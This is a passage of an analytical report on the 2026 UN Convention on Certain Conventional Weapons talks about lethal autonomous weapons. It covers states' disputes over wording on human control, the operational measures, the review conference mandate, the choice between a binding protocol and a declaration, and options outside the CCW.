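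Pakistan replied that people set such limits too, since someone draws the boundary, chooses the target profile and sets the timer. It argued that if the text says only "control", readers could take it to mean that a machine could control itself. Norway called the reversal a major concession but was willing to accept it if the surrounding paragraphs preserved the idea of human control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement that Bonnie Docherty delivered the same day, also asked that "human" go with both words.

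The two sides were closer than their argument about word order suggests. Norway and Pakistan accepted that people need not have constant, direct control. The ICRC said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Under either phrase, a commander could launch the munition into a small, well-studied area without being able to reach it by radio.

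The main disagreement was about what happens when circumstances change, for example when a munition has been searching for 70 minutes and a scout reports refugees entering the area. The chair's August text added that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL. Ireland, and then Norway, proposed that people must also retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement while the system operates. Norway's version expressly covered cases where changing circumstances require a new judgement. Israel wanted to drop the reference to human determination.

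| Proposed wording | Before launch | When the refugees appear |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, August | People determine that the expected effects are lawful | This sentence requires nothing further |
| Ireland and Norway | People make the judgements that the law requires | They must be able to act on a new judgement |
| Israel | No separate determination for each use | The use must still comply with IHL, however the army achieves this |

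IHL already requires attackers to cancel a strike once it becomes apparent that it would cause excessive civilian harm. A commander with no link to the munition cannot cancel the strike, so the Irish and Norwegian wording would have affected which weapons an army could use and how. Norway based its argument on the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I.

Singapore objected that a capacity to intervene throughout the operation amounted to constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. Air defences have only seconds to react, too little time for anyone to intervene. Norway answered that its wording applied only when the law requires a judgement, so nobody would have to intervene if no new judgement was due in those seconds. That seems right for a ship's air-defence gun, but the requirement would still have seriously constrained an army that wants to send munitions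 on two-hour searches through heavy jamming.

Pakistan identified the weakness in the August wording. If a good-faith determination is enough, a commander can satisfy the requirement whatever the weapon can do afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. The chair summarised the adopted report for the states preparing the review conference. His summary mentions a specification of how people exercise control and judgement, but no continuing capacity to act. Türkiye recorded its understanding that the phrase creates no standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control in every phase of use.

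### The measures meant to give the phrase content

The measures in paragraph 36 cover a responsible chain of command, a human assessment of legal duties and ethical concerns, limits on the weapon's effects, a restriction on changes to the mission, and deactivation. Israel had wanted to delete the human assessment, but on 3 September the chair moved the assessment into a separate subparagraph.

The December draft's limits on effects covered types of target, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. It gave no figures, so an army could nominally comply by setting a geographical limit of 500 square kilometres. On 1 September the ICRC acknowledged that the measures contain no thresholds and argued that they should therefore be compulsory. It said the measures leave so much to the user that they would become meaningless if states could also treat them as optional.

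The August suggestions left out the number of engagements on the theory that "scale" already covered it. Norway, Nigeria, Portugal and the ICRC were among those who wanted it restored. Norway argued that if a weapon must stop for a new authorisation after a set number of strikes, a person can compare the results with what the commander intended. For example, an army might launch 12 munitions, and 9% of the objects they identify as tanks might be something else.

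| Strikes before a person checks | Average number of wrong targets | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 17% |
| 12 | 1.08 | 68% |

The check gives someone a chance to notice the burning tractor before the other ten munitions attack, though it does not make any single strike more accurate. It helps even more if the errors share a cause, such as snow, because the other munitions are then likely to make the same mistake. On 3 September the chair said that the paragraph was in essence in line with the 2023 report, with some clarification. That report limits scale but does not mention engagements.

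The December draft barred the system from "significantly" modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in flight. The chair later replaced terms like "significantly" with "material", which he considered technically clearer. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL, because an update within preset limits can be lawful without anyone approving it at the time. Israel's version would let the munition start searching for lorries as well as tanks on its own, as long as attacking them was lawful, while the chair's wording would require a person to authorise that change. Türkiye recorded that 36(d) still allows autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person authorised earlier. The munition may therefore fly around a hill or dodge a missile, but not double its own search area.

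The measure on deactivation is easier to satisfy. The December draft required the weapon to be capable of timely deactivation "and/or" to contain a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it, so a munition with a timer and no radio link complies. It would keep searching until the timer ran out, even if its operator knew about the refugees.

Governments disagreed about whether they had to apply any of these measures. Israel, the United States and South Korea treated them as tools for particular circumstances, and Canada said they were not cumulative obligations. Egypt and the ICRC considered all of them necessary, while Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" made safeguards optional. Norway thought the chair's introductory sentence was clever because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan could accept this, saying that if states could not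 make the list mandatory, they should at least not make it optional.

That sentence helped to produce consensus, but it leaves unclear whether the measures are required in practice. If an army sends the munition out with no time limit, Egypt can cite the paragraph to say that the army ignored a required measure, and Israel can cite the same paragraph to answer that the measure was only an example.

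### Reviews, testing and accountability

The wording of the provision on legal reviews became stronger, but an amendment also weakened it. The December draft said that states "should" conduct reviews, under a heading about measures "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete that phrase so that the measures could become legal requirements. By September, paragraph 37 used "must". But the chair had also amended it to accommodate states with different obligations, and Türkiye understood it to mean that each state reviews weapons according to its own obligations. For Austria, a party to Additional Protocol I, the paragraph restates a treaty duty. Türkiye and the United States are not parties, so on Türkiye's reading "must" may add nothing for them.

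Ukraine wanted a stronger paragraph on weapons reviews. It argued that membership of the protocol does not reliably show which states review their weapons, since some non-parties do and some parties do not. It also argued that reviews are becoming a general international standard, which the text could help to develop. Britain preferred to stay close to the 2019 guiding principle. It most valued the next sentence of the text, which encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily.

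The December draft's rules on testing called for "realistic simulations" of operational use. The August suggestions made them less precise by dropping "realistic", and Australia, Mexico and Ukraine asked for the word to be restored. Britain wanted simulations only when necessary, because other tests may provide the same information. Without "realistic", simulating the munition in clear weather with no civilian traffic could meet the requirement, but it would not show how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank on a busy road.

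A small change of verb form may matter as much. The December text required states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". The chair thought understanding was difficult to ensure, and the September draft required states to ensure only that people *can* understand them. An army could meet the new standard with an accurate manual that its crews have not read, although separate provisions cover training.

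Many delegations wanted the text to require weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Others replied that these terms have no agreed meaning in IHL. Australia, France and Singapore asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", since no recognition software is perfectly predictable. Britain warned that engineers use "traceable" more narrowly than diplomats do, to mean that the data and logic behind an AI system's output can be reconstructed, not that the officer responsible can be found. On 3 September the chair kept the paragraph and added explanations of the terms.

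The text also tells states to reduce automation bias and bias in data. Data can be biased, for instance, when training images contain few vehicles of the types local farmers drive. Ukraine wanted "must" here as well, arguing that reducing bias is part of taking precautions in an attack.

The December draft required states to ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of command, prevent and suppress violations, and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents. The word "must" remained in paragraphs 41 and 42, which appear to be among these provisions. But the chair cut the provision on internal mechanisms down to what he called its essence, so that it would not interfere in states' internal affairs. The text still calls for some kind of mechanism but leaves its design to the state whose forces launched the weapon. Ukraine had argued that the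 duty to suppress and investigate violations is customary law and therefore not purely an internal matter.

### On what terms states agreed

The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement of 128 countries on 5 September, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention has 128 parties, and under the consensus rule their agreement means that none of them objected. Several had explained beforehand why they did not need to object. Portugal told the group on 3 September that the group was not negotiating a treaty or developing new law, which left more room for flexibility, and France also stressed that the text was not a treaty.

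Türkiye made the broadest disclaimer. Besides denying that the elements create obligations, it said that accepting them did not acknowledge any rule of customary law. Otherwise, another government might cite Türkiye's consent as evidence that a customary rule exists. Türkiye also said that the GGE's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one, and that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. The chair agreed to put the statement on record.

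More than 70 states regarded the same text as a basis for negotiations. They and Türkiye could join the consensus because the group recommended only that the review conference endorse the elements "without prejudging" the nature of an instrument and decide by consensus on further work.

Switzerland judged the draft of 3 September on whether it was legally sound, kept the two-tier structure of prohibitions and regulations, and gave states enough to move forward. It found the draft less ambitious than it had wanted but a possible compromise, and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, the United States adopted the same three tests and was satisfied with the second and third. On legal soundness, Switzerland feared that the text might weaken existing law, while the United States feared that it might present as law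 something that was not.

Austria was more critical once the group had finished. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the preparatory meeting the following week that the result was well below its expectations. It said that important paragraphs had been lost and that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought fundamental last-minute changes to a text that had taken three years. It still called the agreement no minor feat and wanted it to serve as the basis for a treaty. It argued that another mandate for discussion would not settle what the group had failed to settle in its last week.

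On 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the July draft or something stronger, arguing that anything less would undo their progress. The text they adopted was weaker in some respects, above all in the phrase on human control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), published on 7 September, the organisation complained that the adopted report did not fully reflect what the group had achieved, but accepted it as a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Campaigners had little to gain from rejecting it, since no other text had the consent of Russia, the United States and China.

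## The November 2026 decision to draft an instrument

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. The CCW parties endorsed the September elements and told the GGE to turn them into an instrument by 2028. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and they left it to the group to recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

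### What the group has to write

The group's central task under the mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises the rest of the final document in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The instrument should specify which principles and requirements of IHL apply to LAWS and how states can implement them, again without prejudging its nature. The group has to consider how existing IHL applies, which measures would help states to implement it, and whether states need to codify and develop the law. Its report must recommend a legal nature and form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

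The mandate allows both kinds of framework and does not require prohibitions. A rule requiring armies to retest the loitering munition's software after every update would be a measure to help implement the law. A rule barring the munition from any area with civilians would forbid some attacks that IHL allows, so the group could include it only if no state objected to developing the law.

The group will meet in Geneva for ten days a year. Its 2027 sessions will run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. Its chair will brief the parties' annual meeting on 10–12 November 2027, and the group will report to the 2028 meeting.

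Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The mandate does go further than the previous one, which covered only elements rather than a complete text. But the group only has to deliver a report by 2028, and it can report that it failed to agree. It finished its work under the previous mandate in September 2026, although that mandate called for completion "preferably before the end of 2025", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

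Campaigners were dismayed that "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". The verb alone probably matters little. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that convention five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the GGE does not know what form its instrument will take. Dropping the word "protocol" was therefore more serious than dropping "negotiate".

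### The proposals on the table

The table compares the three mandates that circulated before the conference with the one the parties adopted, and gives the number of formal meeting days before each deadline.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 |
| Committee chair | Binding protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 30 |
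| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 30 |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 20 |

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements during treaty talks instead of holding another round of discussions. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that their draft mandate contained no specific bans or limits. Under the mandate, negotiators would build on the GGE's conclusions, above all the elements. A government could therefore support it without committing to, for example, a ban on targeting people.

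Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, issued the second proposal on 23 October as the designated chair of one of the conference's main committees (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The proposal gave negotiators a year longer than the seven states had proposed. According to Løvold, a clear majority backed it early in the conference week, while about a dozen states also supported the one-year deadline.

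In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and repeated its 2020 view that nobody had shown a need for new law. The five-year mandate it proposed would have ended with a report to the next review conference in 2031.

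Russia resisted negotiations of any kind and, according to Jurist, held to its position that existing IHL is enough.

The adopted mandate combines Schialer's deadline with the number of meeting days per year that the United States proposed. That gives the group less formal time than any of the three proposals would have, and ten days less than it needed to agree on the elements alone.

### A week without an agenda

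The conference never adopted its agenda. On the eve of the meeting, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak. The European Union, which attends as an observer, stood to lose most. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the dispute disrupted the opening day, and Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda.

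By the end of the week the parties had also failed to adopt rules of procedure or the introductory part of a final declaration. They could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, as a review conference ordinarily does. This affected other subjects besides autonomous weapons. The United Kingdom (2025) had written that many parties wanted to discuss the protocol on incendiary weapons, and had expected them to do so in the run-up to the conference.

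The final document does not record who objected or why. Press reports link Russia and the observers to the missing agenda, but it is less clear that the same dispute stopped the declaration. The parties still adopted a mandate, so the procedural dispute did not by itself prevent them from agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

The mandate's wording grew weaker from Thursday evening onwards. Much of the bargaining was private, and Løvold has given the most detailed public account of it. By Thursday evening, every operative part of Schialer's proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Delegates had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs in the group's 2023 mandate. Under another disputed sentence, the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

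The term "framework protocol" appeared on Friday afternoon. Hardly anyone seemed to know what it meant, since the CCW is itself a framework convention. The wording then changed to a plain protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to the same instrument without the presumption. The text that followed at 2 a.m. left the instrument's status open but kept "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations at all.

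Løvold's conclusion that Russia and the United States got what they wanted is only partly right. Both kept a veto, but the American proposal for an explicitly non-binding text failed, and a protocol remains possible. Treaty supporters also have a veto, so in 2028 they can refuse to recommend a non-binding document, just as supporters of the cluster munitions ban blocked a weak protocol in 2011. If neither side gives way, the group may produce a draft without agreeing on its legal status.

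### What legal form would change

The dispute over form is easy to mistake for a dispute over how strict the rules should be. The main legal differences are these:

| | Binding protocol | Non-binding document |
|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | Binds only states that join, and enters into force six months after the twentieth does | Governments can endorse it immediately |
| **Reservations** | A state may exclude or modify a provision, within limits | No need for any, since a state can simply not follow a provision |
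| **Domestic law** | Often requires parliamentary approval and sometimes new legislation | A ministry can adopt it by order |
| **Amendment** | Binds only the parties that accept it | Governments can agree on a new version at a meeting |
| **Compliance** | A breach is unlawful, and other parties can demand that it stop | A breach has only a political cost |

The instrument's legal form makes little difference to rules that restate IHL. An army that directs the munition at civilians breaks the law whether states adopt a protocol, a declaration or no instrument at all.

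The choice between a protocol and a declaration matters a great deal for limits that go further than existing law. Suppose two neighbouring states accept a rule against using autonomous munitions wherever civilians are present, and one of them launches such a munition at a tank beside a village. The attack is proportionate and the crew has taken every feasible precaution, so it is unlawful only if the rule is in a protocol. The neighbour could then demand that such attacks stop, whereas under a declaration it could only complain.

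Reservations can undo much of a protocol's protection. When the United States accepted the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009, it reserved the right to use them against military targets among civilians where it judged that they would do less harm than other weapons. A similar reservation to a protocol on LAWS would let an army send an autonomous weapon into a town whenever it judged that artillery would do more harm. Negotiators could prohibit reservations, but some states might then refuse to join.

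If operational rules were legally binding, an army that skipped the required tests would be in breach on the day it fielded the munition, even if no one had yet been hurt. As with the mine protocol, though, other states could rarely check this without access to test records.

The American argument about revision is strongest for recognition software's test standards, which will need frequent updates that some parties might accept while others kept the old version. The argument is much weaker for a ban on targeting people, which does not depend on the state of the software. Ratification is also slower than endorsement. The protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years to enter into force, and in the United States two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve a new protocol. But a government can apply a protocol's rules while it waits.

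A government can carry out either a declaration or a CCW protocol through an order like the Pentagon's directive, but a later government can withdraw from a declaration more easily. A minister can abandon a declaration immediately, while leaving a protocol requires a year's notice, and a state at war when that year ends remains bound until the war is over.

The mixed instrument that delegates considered on Friday night could have suited the subject well by combining binding limits on use with voluntary technical standards that are easier to revise. But the formula did not settle which provisions would be binding, so a government hostile to limits could have accepted it and then argued for making them all voluntary.

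### How many states want a treaty

The published counts of support range from about 70 to 163 because they measure different things. The lowest, from Automated Decision Research, covers states that supported the GGE's rolling text as a basis for negotiations. It was last updated on 4 September, the day the group adopted the final elements, so it does not measure how many of those states would accept the final version. Løvold considers that version heavily watered down. A state could also want a treaty but think the rolling text is too weak to start from.

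Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument halfway through the review conference. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" one, which is a looser test. If all of them were CCW parties, they made up about three-quarters of the membership. In October, Løvold cited a separate tally by campaigners of 130 countries that had signalled support for a new treaty. That tally draws on positions governments have taken over time and extends beyond the CCW.

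The highest figure, 163 states, comes from a recorded vote rather than a campaigner's interpretation of speeches. On 29 October 2026, these states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a draft resolution urging the CCW parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. Nine abstained, including China. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The ICRC (2026) had asked in June for such a resolution to build pressure before the conference.

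The vote shows how isolated the opponents of negotiation were. Around 65 UN members are outside the CCW, so even if all of them voted yes, nearly 100 of the 163 yes votes came from CCW parties. Some of the 163 states may not want a treaty, since a government that prefers a political declaration could also vote for negotiating an "instrument".

Support has also held up as the request has become more demanding. In 2025, 156 states backed a milder resolution, which Stop Killer Robots criticised because it only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" and didn't provide for further consultations in New York. But neither resolution moved the subject out of the CCW. Some of the 163 might oppose a treaty conference outside it, and states have not yet voted on one.

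### Whether to leave the CCW

Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people will now have to work outside the CCW. They could ask the General Assembly to convene a treaty conference that decides by majority, or a group of them could start its own talks, as Norway did on cluster munitions. The CCW's record supports the case for leaving. Bot Mutiny repeats the Guardian's observation that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, although strictly speaking this overlooks the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants.

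The ICRC's response was less definite. On 21 November it regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and again called for a treaty. In August it and the United Nations had said that the conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Reaching binding rules through the conference will now take at least two years longer.

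The case for staying in the CCW is that rules made without the major military powers would not restrict their weapons. 日本時事新聞 argues that if Russia, China, North Korea and the United States stayed out of a treaty, Japan would accept limits that none of its armed neighbours had to observe. This is a real disadvantage for a country that expects to fight one of them. However, the CCW does not fully solve the problem either, because North Korea is not a party and any member can decline to join a new protocol. The protocol on blinding lasers, which required very little, had 111 parties in May 2026 out of a possible 128.

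If negotiations moved to the General Assembly, the United States and Russia could still attend and vote, but they would lose their veto and might stay away. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of them has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could still bind many states that buy loitering munitions, but it would probably draw on less practical knowledge about testing them, because the states with the most experience would have contributed little.

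The Arms Trade Treaty, which states negotiated under a consensus rule, suggests another course. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked its adoption in March 2013, its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise work in the GGE until 2028 and take the draft to the General Assembly if one or two states blocked it. The threat of a vote there might also discourage states from blocking the draft in the GGE.

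This course depends on the draft still being worth adopting. To keep the cooperation of Russia and the United States until 2028, the other parties may have to give up the limits on targets, areas and supervision that they wanted from a treaty. In 2013, by contrast, the Assembly voted on a text that its supporters already liked. A GGE draft without those limits would need new negotiations in New York, and the two years in Geneva would have saved little time.
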